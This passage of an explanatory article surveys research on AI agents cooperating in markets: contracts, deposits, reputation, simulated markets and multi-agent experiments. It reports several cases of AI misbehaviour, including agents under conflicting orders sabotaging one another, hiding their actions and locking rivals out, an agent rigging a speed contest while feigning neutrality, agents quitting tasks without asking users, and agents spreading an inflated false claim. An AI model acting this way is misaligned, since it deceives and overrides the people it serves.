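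Individual players can also do badly when the average is high, because contracts move points between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected, while Qwen earned 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

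### What selection changed

These averages give every model an equal share of the population, but deployers in a real market would presumably drop models that do badly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly increasing the share of models that scored above average and reducing the share of the rest.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After 1,000 steps of selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
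| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. When a mechanism was in place, selection favoured models that cooperated with others like themselves, and nearly all the remaining differences between the mechanisms disappeared. Contracts initially did better than mediation because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator, even when a good one was available. Once such models became rare, the two mechanisms did equally well.

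Selection also removed models that had done well at the expense of others. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen began with the second-highest score and finished with the second-lowest, because its advantage faded as the population changed. The simulation left out reputation because players in that setup change partners every round, so it doesn't produce a score for one model against another.

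### Why reputation came last

Reputation may have done poorly in *CoopEval* because agents had to interpret a list of past moves. With this mechanism, they expressed uncertainty about their partner's intentions in 58% of their explanations, far more than with any other. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where gossip greatly increased cooperation, agents instead read written judgements of a donor's conduct.

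They also made poor use of their partners' histories. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, although a good record should be more valuable then.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article about the project, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs outright. A mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. Records require an agent to work out what past behaviour predicts and how to respond, and extra detail can make this harder. This would explain why the extended records did worse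 than the basic ones, even though the theory favours the extended ones.

The ranking therefore applies to particular implementations of each mechanism. Tewolde points out that *CoopEval* tested only one or two versions of each, that the success of contracts and mediation may depend on the voting procedure, and that the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as bad conduct. Reputation could work better in a marketplace that recorded reasons and judgements.

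The program running the game also tracked every move and automatically transferred points under the contracts, so nobody could cheat unnoticed or dispute what had happened. Buyers of research or software tests rarely have this advantage.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The idea of binding contracts between AI agents comes from earlier work in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In 2023 Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let such programs agree on transfers of reward before they acted. According to Tewolde and colleagues, a 2024 version of that work shows that some kinds of contract can rule out every equilibrium with a lower total payoff, though the players may end up with very unequal shares. The programs could bargain only over the numbers in a fixed form of contract.

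*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gave language models more freedom. Two copies of a model played on a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, but one player starts with almost all red chips and the other with almost all blue. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

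In the main version, players can't exchange chips directly. Instead, they promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can break these promises. Without a contract, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

Before the game, the players could spend up to eight turns negotiating one of three kinds of contract.

1. In a coded contract about squares, the players agree which squares each will pay for. Another language model, the judge, turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must accept it. A program then transfers the chips automatically. A player that can't deliver a promised chip immediately loses all its points.
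2. In a plain-language contract about squares, there is no list. The judge rereads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
3. In a contract about points, a player promises the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal. The judge writes down the terms, and a program makes the transfer at the end.

| | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both reached the goal |
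|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% |
| Coded contract about squares | 89% | 79% |
| Plain-language contract about squares | 75% | 57% |
| Contract about points | 78% | 62% |

The plain-language contracts failed because the players treated them as complete when they were not. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract about squares covered only about 1.3 chips per player, so the players still had to make further deals. They made far fewer under a plain-language contract than under a coded one, and when they declined a deal, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under a coded one. A poor judge was not the cause, since Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, and in all three it confused a square with a nearby one.

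Contracts mattered most when one side had to rely on a promise. In another version where players exchanged chips on the spot, the coded contract raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. The ticket company's deal is closer to the main version, because one side always has to perform first.

A contract that both sides accept can still favour one of them. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the coded contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but gave the stronger player no measurable gain. Contracts about points were often lopsided, and in 39% of those on these boards, only one player received anything. When GPT-4.1 could see how dependent its partner was, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it could not.

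The six models in this experiment were older or smaller, and most played each board only once under each condition. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the results don't show how a weak negotiator would do against a strong one from another deployer.

### A deposit in the running example

A contract is worth little if the testing agent's deployer can disappear before it pays. A deposit avoids this by collecting the money in advance. Suppose the ticket company pays for the tests up front, and the testing agent places D dollars with a marketplace, which it loses if somebody shows that its tests were careless. Carelessness saves it 3 dollars. If buyers catch a careless job with probability q, careful work pays if

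qD ≥ 3.

When buyers catch one careless job in ten, a deposit must be at least 30 dollars to deter carelessness. Charging 30 dollars for a new name would deter the same agent, but a careful agent gets its deposit back. The deposit also works on an agent's last job, because it doesn't depend on future business.

Escrow secures the buyer's payment of 10 dollars instead. It protects the testing agent against a buyer that won't pay, but gives it little reason to be careful. Carelessness saves the agent 3 dollars and costs it only 1 dollar on average, because it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and losing the payment. Escrow alone is enough only if buyers catch at least three careless jobs in ten. If they catch one in ten, escrow combined with a deposit of 20 dollars is enough.

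In the only experiment with language models that bears on this, by Lei and colleagues, sellers lied less when they could stake money on their claims. The payoffs didn't fully explain the change, so the experiment is weak evidence for how large a deposit an agent would respond to.

### The cost of locked money

The marketplace has to hold a deposit until a fault would probably have shown up. If refund errors can take 90 days to surface, an agent that does 100 jobs a day has 9,000 deposits outstanding, or 270,000 dollars. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this costs about 74 cents a job, which the agent can afford from its profit of 6 dollars. But a small deployer may be unable to raise the 270,000 dollars.

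One deposit can cover several jobs at once. Suppose an agent is working on ten jobs, has a one in ten chance of being caught if it is careless on any one of them, and loses the whole deposit if it is caught even once. Being careless on all ten saves 30 dollars, but the chance of getting caught at least once is 65%. A shared deposit of about 46 dollars is therefore enough to make carelessness unprofitable, compared with 300 dollars for ten separate deposits. This assumes that each buyer's chance of noticing is independent of the others'. If the buyers would either all catch the same fault or all miss it, the chance of getting caught stays at one in ten and the shared deposit must be 300 dollars.

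### False claims and honest arbiters

A 30-dollar deposit on a 10-dollar job gives a dishonest buyer a reason to make a false complaint. The marketplace can limit the buyer's award to its actual loss of 18 dollars. The other 12 dollars should go to neither the buyer nor the arbiter, because whoever receives them gains from a guilty verdict.

A complaint fee also helps, as it did for the private judge at the trade fair. If one false claim in twenty succeeds and the award is 18 dollars, a false claim earns the buyer 90 cents on average. A fee of 1 dollar, refunded only if the buyer wins, makes false claims unprofitable.

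Honest mistakes can still cause a careful agent to lose its deposit wrongly. If this happens with probability f, the deposit must be at least 3/(q − f). In the table, q stays at one in ten.

| Careful jobs wrongly penalised | Deposit needed | Average loss to a careful agent per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30.00 | $0 |
| 1 in 50 | $37.50 | $0.75 |
| 1 in 20 | $60.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 in 15 | $90.00 | $6.00 |

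If the arbiter wrongly punishes a careful agent one time in fifteen, the lost deposits cost the agent its entire profit, and the agent will leave the market. Raising the deposit therefore makes up for a low chance of detecting cheating only if the arbiter rarely punishes innocent agents.

Each arrangement thus depends on somebody who can establish a fact and has no reason to lie about it.

| | What somebody has to verify | Who has to be honest | Money locked up in the example | False claim to guard against |
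|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with payments | Whether each side kept the terms | Whoever enforces the payments | None, but the debtor may disappear | Either side invents a breach |
| Escrow | Whether the work is acceptable | Whoever releases the money | The buyer's $10 | The buyer rejects good work |
| Deposit | Whether the work was careless | Whoever can seize the deposit | The subcontractor's $30, or $20 with escrow | The buyer reports careful work as careless |
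| Mediator | Who has delegated | The mediator | None | An agent claims to have delegated but acts for itself |

The ERC-8183 draft allows the client to act as its own evaluator, which leaves the escrow without an independent arbiter. The judge in the board game was reliable, but it only had to decide whether an agreement mentioned a particular square. Judging how carefully somebody tested a refund system is much harder. For open-ended research, where nobody can write the terms precisely, a deposit may just move the dispute to the arbiter.

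### Cooperation between similar agents

Two agents could also cooperate without records, money or a third party if each expects the other to reason as it does. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma above believes its partner will make the same choice with probability x and will otherwise defect. It then expects 2x points from cooperating and 1 point from defecting, so it should cooperate if x is above one half.

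Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar player will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't affect the partner, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does. The disagreement matters more in practice for AI agents than for people, because two agents may run on the same model.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a score from 0 to 100% for how similar they were to their partner, then had them play a single round. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

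The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources ranged from moral dilemmas and personality tests to coin tosses and die rolls, which reveal nothing about a partner. The source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when a high score came from random numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly identified these scores as meaningless, but when the score reached 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

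In a further test, Kundu and colleagues gave the models scores based on their real answers. They either calculated how often two models agreed or had each model judge the other's answers and reasoning. The table shows the payoffs on the same scale as before, where 0 is mutual defection and 1 is mutual cooperation.

| Source of the score | Calculated agreement | The models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
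| Moral choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality test | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Problems in decision theory | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Very hard exam questions | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The weakness is clearest on the exam questions. The models often gave different answers, so their calculated similarity scores were low and almost none of them cooperated. When the models judged one another instead, they still considered themselves similar and cooperated for that reason.

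Kundu and colleagues rank the better versions of the similarity score second among the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, just above mediation, but they compare prisoner's dilemma results with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84, so a similarity score based on moral choices would come fourth. Even this comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

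A buyer has little reason to rely on such a score, because a dishonest deployer could invent a high one and many models would respond to it. The theory also covers only games in which both sides face the same choice, but in a subcontract one side does the work and the other pays. An agent that reasons exactly like its buyer may still decide differently when it is the one that can save 3 dollars.

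## What has happened when AI agents were left to work for one another?

Most experiments on cooperation change one rule in a small game. In a working market, prices, records, memory and the replacement of agents all act at once, and one can cancel the effect of another. Researchers have begun to build systems that combine these features. Such systems are closer to real markets than a prisoner's dilemma is, but it is harder to tell which feature produced a given result.

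### One job in Diagon

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, built a simulated market called Diagon. Its 25 agents run on small, cheap models from five families (DeepSeek, GLM, GPT, Gemini and Claude), and each has one of five skills, such as coding or data science. An agent starts with 1 dollar and receives two tasks a round from a pool of 234. It can't do its own tasks, so it has to hire other agents. The researchers ran the basic version three times, for 24 rounds each time.

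Harder tasks pay more. Suppose a task costs $0.08 in tokens and a standard model solves it half the time. The reward is then 10 × 5 × $0.08/0.5 = $8. The 5 is the client's markup over cost, and the 10 represents a bundle of similar work, so the cost of doing the job also rises tenfold, to $0.80. The job then goes through six steps.

1. Posting. The market lists the task with its reward and the average share of the agreed price that this buyer has paid on past jobs.
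2. Bidding. Other agents send sealed bids with a price and a plan. Suppose one asks for 4 dollars.
3. Choice. The buyer compares prices, plans and records. If it rejects every bid, the task returns later with a reward 15% higher.
4. Execution. The winner picks one of three Claude models and a level of effort, then starts a temporary worker that does the task and ends.
5. Payment. The buyer inspects the result and pays between 50 and 100% of the price, here 2 to 4 dollars, at its own discretion.
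6. Record. The market adds that percentage to the records of both sides, where everyone can see it.

Every six rounds, the poorest agent leaves and the richest gets a successor with the same model and skill. The successor has no record, and the market shows its average as zero.

The winner can save money in step 4 by choosing a weak model, and the buyer can save money in step 5 by underpaying. The ticket company's deal has the same two temptations, but the ticket company loses money when its tests are careless. According to the profit formula, a buyer in Diagon collects the 8 dollars however bad the work is.

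### Richer agents and many disputes

Liu and colleagues report that agents trading in the market ended with 3.2 times the wealth of agents in a version where each did its own tasks.

| | Market | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | $166.00 | $50.50 |
| Average quality of work, from 0 to 1 | 0.545 | 0.459 |
| Tasks solved | 59.3% | 49.7% |

The comparison exaggerates the gains from trade because the two versions pay differently. An agent working alone receives the reward multiplied by the quality of its work. At the average quality of 0.459, it earns $3.67 for an $8 task, while a buyer and contractor in the market always have the full $8 to share. The same formulas imply that lone agents receiving full rewards would have ended with at least $109, closing about half the gap. Lone agents could also decline tasks, and they had no bids to read or records to protect.

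Quality is a fairer measure because the payment rule doesn't inflate it. Quality rose by about 0.09, which fits the idea that trade brings tasks to agents with the right skill.

About 42% of the market's transactions ended in a dispute. In Diagon, a dispute means only that the buyer paid less than 95% of the price, since there is no complaint procedure or judge. The table covers all 1,957 jobs in the three runs.

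| Quality of the work | Jobs | Average share of the price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Failed completely | 718 | 59% |
| Less than half right | 78 | 67% |
| At least half right | 358 | 87% |
| Fully right | 803 | 98% |

These figures imply that about four in five disputes concerned work that was less than half right. Buyers also disputed 14% of the better jobs, but most of those also had errors. Buyers rarely underpaid for perfect work, although this would have saved them up to 2 dollars in the example. They paid nearly the full price for about one bad job in six.

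Diagon's main problem was therefore failed work. Some of the tasks may have been too hard, but the incentives to succeed were also weak. On a 4-dollar contract, a failed job paid the contractor 2.37 dollars on average and a perfect one 3.92. Using a stronger model that raised the chance of success from 40% to 60% would have earned the contractor only 31 cents more on average, which might not have covered the cost of the model.

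Agents with better payment records also ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. This is weak evidence that reputation brings in work, because being paid in full improves a contractor's record and also earns it more money. Like a simple count of bad jobs, the record doesn't distinguish justified punishment from cheating. If a buyer pays half for a worthless result, the 50% goes on the buyer's record as well as the contractor's.

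Liu and colleagues also see lasting relationships in the trade data. Agents hired back those that had hired them far more often than the 8% the researchers expected by chance. But each run had about 650 trades among 25 agents, so even if buyers had hired at random throughout, about two thirds of the hires would have been returned at some point.

### Visible families, honest agents and fast replacement

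Liu and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time. Letting agents see each other's model family had the largest effect, reducing trade between families from 86% of the total to 67%. Random hiring would give 83%, since 20 of an agent's 24 possible partners belong to other families. Trade was therefore close to the chance rate when families were hidden, but agents that could see them hired from their own family about twice as often as chance would predict.

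Liu and colleagues argue that this split destroyed the gains from specialisation. But the 25 agents were divided among five families and five skills, so each family may well have had one agent with each skill. In that case, agents trading only within their family would still have had access to every skill. A buyer could also have good reason to know a seller's family, for instance to avoid hiring two testers that overlook the same faults.

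Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes than telling them to be adversarial, and contractors earned less. Liu and colleagues attribute the disputes to honest judgement of poor work. About two jobs in five were poor, and buyers paid nearly in full for some of those, so a more truthful buyer would dispute more of them. The extra disputes are a failure only if they were about good work. Telling agents to be adversarial mainly made them trade more within their own families, and those told to be collaborative delivered worse work.

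Every measured outcome got worse when three agents were replaced every three rounds instead of one every six. That is six times as fast, or 24 replacements over the whole run instead of four, though Liu and colleagues describe it as triple the pressure. Each newcomer started with a payment average of zero, the worst possible record, so buyers had less and less useful information. Selection strengthened cooperation in *CoopEval*, but that paper tested it with mechanisms that did not depend on newcomers earning a public record.

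The market also needs jobs large enough to be worth negotiating over. When Liu and colleagues removed the tenfold multiplier, agents went bankrupt because reading bids and judging work cost more than the jobs brought in.

Liu and colleagues ran each of these variations only once. They justify this by the small differences between their three basic runs, in which average wealth ranged from 154 to 177 dollars and disputes from 40 to 44%. But results may be less stable in a market with different rules. The very small p-values they report don't show that one run is enough either, because they come from comparing individual agents. Agents in one market affect one another, so a single early quarrel between families could influence all 25.

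### What reputation is worth in AI-Work

In Diagon, the quality of work depends partly on how much the contractor chooses to spend. Agents have no such choice in AI-Work, a simulated gig market that Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar first presented in December 2025 and describe in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026). An agent's hidden skill determines how well it works, so it can't choose to do a job less well. In each round, it either bids for work or gives up that round's income to train. AI-Work therefore tests adverse selection rather than moral hazard.

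The platform chooses the suppliers, mainly by a score that combines reputation with price:

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget/bid)^0.4.

Suppose a testing agent with a reputation of 0.8 asks for the ticket company's whole budget of 10 dollars. A rival with a reputation of 0.6 must bid 6.50 dollars to get the same score, so the better reputation is worth 3.50 dollars on this job.

Recent jobs count more toward an agent's reputation than old ones. At one setting Chiu and colleagues use, a job's weight falls by 15% with each new job. An agent with a long perfect record then has a reputation of about 0.93, which drops to 0.80 after one complete failure and regains half of that loss after four or five good jobs. The score would therefore drop quickly if someone swapped in a cheaper model under an established name and its work was worse, but an agent that cheated could also recover its reputation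 quickly.

Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds. The table shows four of these ten competitors, with reputation on a five-star scale.

| | Market share | Reputation | Winning bid as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
| Always bid on the highest-paid jobs | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% |

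Reputation alone was a poor predictor of total earnings, with a correlation of only about 0.19 across all ten competitors. GPT-OSS won by bidding low, and GPT-5 earned almost as much with one of the worst reputations.

Chiu and colleagues also had GPT-5 agents reason about their own strengths, their rivals and their long-term plans before each decision. These agents each won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Their reputations were slightly lower (2.83 stars compared with 2.97), so greater trust doesn't explain their larger share. An agent can gain market share only by taking it from others, so the result doesn't show that buyers benefit when all suppliers reason this way.

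The platform's rules affected buyers more clearly. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another, and late in the run winning bids averaged 61% of the budget instead of 71%. Such low prices also weaken an agent's reason to protect its reputation. In the main experiment, agents that could see the prices also trained less. Paying for the quality delivered instead of a flat fee raised the buyers' benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale, though its effect on training varied between versions.

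AI-Work also illustrates how copying affects competition, since an agent that can take many jobs at once can win every job for which it is the best bidder. In tests with agents that acted at random, inequality fell from 0.70 to 0.24 on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality, as the number of job types rose from 1 to 64. Giving agents a separate reputation for each skill leaves room for specialists. The simulation omits disputes, verification and false feedback, so its reputations are more reliable than a real market's would be.

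### Agents on shared projects

Many agents work together without paying one another. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. An agent contributed by proposing a change, which the group could merge into the common version.

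Anthropic measured how many proposals made it into the common version and how far agents worked on the same files.

| Models | Proposals merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | They edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Little, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

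In the groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 proposals and the Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980, and both groups abandoned many of them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts by hardly depending on one another. A group can therefore have a high merge rate with little cooperation. Every group's game ran at an unusable speed and had a confusing interface.

Naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take its assignments made little difference. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that the journalist Evan Ratliff had a similar experience with a company staffed by AI agents. His chief executive held the title only in its written instructions and had no technical control over the others. The same article describes a Google DeepMind study in which a real hierarchy did help. That study also found that teams often do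 worse than a single agent, unless the task splits into independent parts.

Forty-five Mythos Preview agents searched for software vulnerabilities while sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. They found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents searching separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability found, so most of the group's apparent advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look.

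Sharing becomes harder when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An agent lost nothing by asking and might get its own job through sooner, but the congestion affected every agent. The agents in *SCARCE*, which could negotiate and had to bid for machine time, sometimes took turns instead.

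Similarity between agents makes such congestion worse. When 30 agents built on the same model started the game project together, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. Copies of one model will also tend to try to use the same resource at the same time. If buyers in a market hire a thousand copies of one successful agent, this kind of congestion is likely even if none of the copies means any harm.

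### Agents with incompatible instructions

The most serious conflicts in Anthropic's experiments arose from contradictory orders. Three instances of the same model were told to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. There were 120 runs per model, each lasting four hours.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, concealed what they were doing and in many runs locked the others out of the machine. Each agent was carrying out a legitimate instruction that couldn't succeed alongside the other two, and none had a fee to gain or computing to save.

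Models differed most in how they ended the conflict. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent usually won by force or the fight was still going after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents recognised that they had conflicting orders, cleaned up the damage and often asked a human to decide. Not all of these runs were peaceful throughout, because some Mythos agents locked the others out before restoring their access.

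In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a speed contest between the three versions and let the winner keep the program. The agent writing in Rust chose measurements that would probably favour Rust while trying to appear neutral. The losing agents then ended the dispute by giving up their tasks without asking the users who had set them.

The basic problem was that nobody had decided which language the program should use. A higher fee for careful work or a better record of past conduct wouldn't have settled that question. One person with authority over the shared machine could have prevented the conflict.

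### Poor incentives, poor instructions or lack of skill

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) created the best-known classification of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They closely studied 150 records of agents at work, identified 14 types of failure, and then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems. In the April 2025 version, they attributed 41.8% of failures to specification and system design, 36.9% to misalignment between agents, and 21.3% to problems with checking the result. "Misalignment" here means that the agents failed to work together properly, not necessarily that they had different goals.

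Improving the system raised success even with the same model. In one software-writing system, clearer roles added 9.4 percentage points to the success rate, and an extra check of the final result added 15.6. This shows that a group can fail for reasons other than its members' ability. But Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which all agents serve one deployer, so their breakdown of failures can't be used to estimate how often conflicts of interest would cause failures on an open market. They also studied old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

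Classifying a failure often doesn't reveal its cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,430 records in which agents handled evidence badly and 1,390 in which they misunderstood the task or reasoned badly. In 764 records, an agent guessed or assumed something without enough evidence, and in 300 it ignored a useful result or failed to pass it on. An agent that guesses may not know how to find the answer, or it may be skipping the search to save effort.

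In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate these causes with an experiment. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed for their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told them all to maximise the group's revenue, but an agent's own score rose only when it completed its own tasks. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange. When a program made all the requests, agents only had to share what they knew. When a program answered them, agents only had to ask for what they needed and finish their tasks.

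| Model | Normal game | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

The figures are tasks completed as a share of what perfect play achieves. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but had trouble asking for it and finishing tasks, which suggests it lacked skill. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly once it no longer had to help anyone, so it could do the tasks and had apparently been withholding information. A 10% bonus for sharing helped models like o3, while step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the results of models that lacked skill.

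The result for o3-mini fits this explanation less well. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game but did much worse when a program made the requests. Perhaps it couldn't handle the larger number of requests. Yadav and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old, so their method may be more useful than their ranking of the models.

Anthropic found a similar difficulty in groups whose members had no reason to withhold anything. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were private ones spread among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. The groups tended to settle on the wrong option before the private facts had any effect.

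Agents that serve different owners can have all these problems at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent can bargain in bad faith without its owner asking for it or knowing about it, so an agent's bad conduct toward a partner doesn't prove its owner had a bad motive.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate owners and private information had to work together. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and the tasks ranged from shared legal work to contract negotiations. Agents usually contacted a partner only if their instructions named the documents that partner held. One agent preparing an antitrust case reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although it could have asked another agent that had it. Limits such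 as a maximum price also changed or disappeared when one agent passed part of a task to another.

The harm from a conflict of interest did not always show in the final result. In a dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same settlement of 24,000 dollars, which passed all ten checks. But the seller's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault and scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. In separate contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements could have been better for at least one side without hurting the other.

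Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a partner's factual claim. They relied largely on automated labelling, so they may have missed some cases, and they don't claim to measure how often each failure occurs. Anthropic's experiments suggest that recent models can notice lies when several reports overlap. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when one of its four sources lied often, compared with 62% for the Sonnet models. But those agents only had to compare reports they already had, not spend time or money getting new evidence.

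A false claim can grow as agents pass it on. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents pursue shared projects. The agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million people. The agents keep short summaries of their past work, which often keep a conclusion but leave out the doubts that came with it.

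In the runs Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, checks against the facts happened only when the rules required them. One program compared a release's numbers with the expected ones and failed the release when they differed. But when a security agent found a malicious package and told its partner to block the release, no rule required the partner to comply, and it shipped the code.

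## Who answers when a subcontractor down the chain fails?

When an agent deletes the wrong files, somebody has to bear the loss. In a chain of subcontractors, that agent may belong to a firm the victim has never heard of, and other agents may have made the mistake more likely. Liability rules determine who pays, and they also affect how carefully each deployer chooses, instructs and checks the agents it hires.

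### One loss and three rules

Suppose the ticket company hires a testing agent, which has a data agent put fake orders in the company's database. The data agent hires a storage agent to remove them after the tests, telling it to clear out the old orders. The storage agent also deletes a month of real orders, without making a backup. The testing agent never checks what the others are about to delete. The loss costs the ticket company 100,000 dollars.

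The three agents have different deployers, here called the testing firm, the data firm and the storage firm. Suppose a court finds the storage firm 60% at fault, the data firm 30% and the testing firm 10%. The storage firm has only 5,000 dollars, and the other two can pay whatever they owe. The table shows how much of the loss each party bears in the end.

| | Each firm answers only for its own fault | The first contractor answers for everyone below it | All three are jointly liable |
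|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket company | $55,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Testing firm | $10,000 | $10,000 | $23,750 |
| Data firm | $30,000 | $85,000 | $71,250 |
| Storage firm | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Under the first-contractor rule, the testing firm pays the ticket company 100,000 dollars. It then recovers 90,000 from the data firm, which can get only 5,000 from the storage firm. Under joint liability, the ticket company can collect the full sum from any of the three. The two solvent firms then share what the storage firm can't pay, in proportion to their fault.

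The rules lead to different choices of subcontractor. Suppose a cheap storage agent charges 2 dollars and deletes real data once in 10,000 jobs, while a careful one charges 5 dollars and does so once in 100,000. The expected loss is 10 dollars a job with the cheap agent and 1 dollar with the careful one, so the careful one is better overall. But a data firm that bears only 30% of any loss expects to pay 5.00 dollars a job with the cheap agent, including the fee, and 5.30 with the careful one, so it hires the cheap one. If it bears 71% or 85% of the loss, it hires the careful one.

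The choice of sub-agent can greatly affect how often errors occur. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compared agents that read documents themselves with agents that had a sub-agent read for them. Errors were no more common with delegation when the sub-agent was the same strong model, but they rose as the sub-agent got weaker.

A firm's incentive to give clear instructions depends on what the victim can prove. Suppose the data agent could prevent the loss by spending 1 dollar to name the exact batch of fake orders. If each firm answers only for its own fault, and the ticket company can always prove that the instructions were vague, vague instructions cost the data firm an average of 3 dollars a job. If the ticket company can prove this only one time in five, the average falls to 60 cents, which is less than the cost of clear instructions. Under the first-contractor rule, the ticket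 company only has to show that the testing firm promised to leave real orders alone and that those orders are gone. The firms in the chain, which hold the instructions and logs, then argue about fault among themselves.

Making the first contractor answer for the chain gives it the most reason to monitor subcontractors that can't pay. Suppose the testing firm could spend 2 dollars to check the list of orders before deletion, which would prevent nine losses in ten. The check would save 9 dollars a job overall, but the testing firm, bearing 10% of the loss, would save only 90 cents and so wouldn't check. It bears 10% even under the first-contractor rule, because it can pass the rest on. The data firm, which bears 85%, would do the check instead. But if the data firm had only 20,000 dollars, the testing firm would be left with 75,000 of the loss and would have good reason to check.

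Joint liability protects the victim about as well, but a wealthy firm may have to pay for the mistakes of firms it didn't choose. Larger firms could refuse to work in the same chain as a small storage firm.

Another weakness of the own-fault rule is that sometimes no firm is at fault, and a victim who has to prove fault then gets nothing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that a failure can spread through well-behaved agents without the kind of direct cause that courts look for, and that each part may have worked within its specification.

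### A deployer that cannot pay

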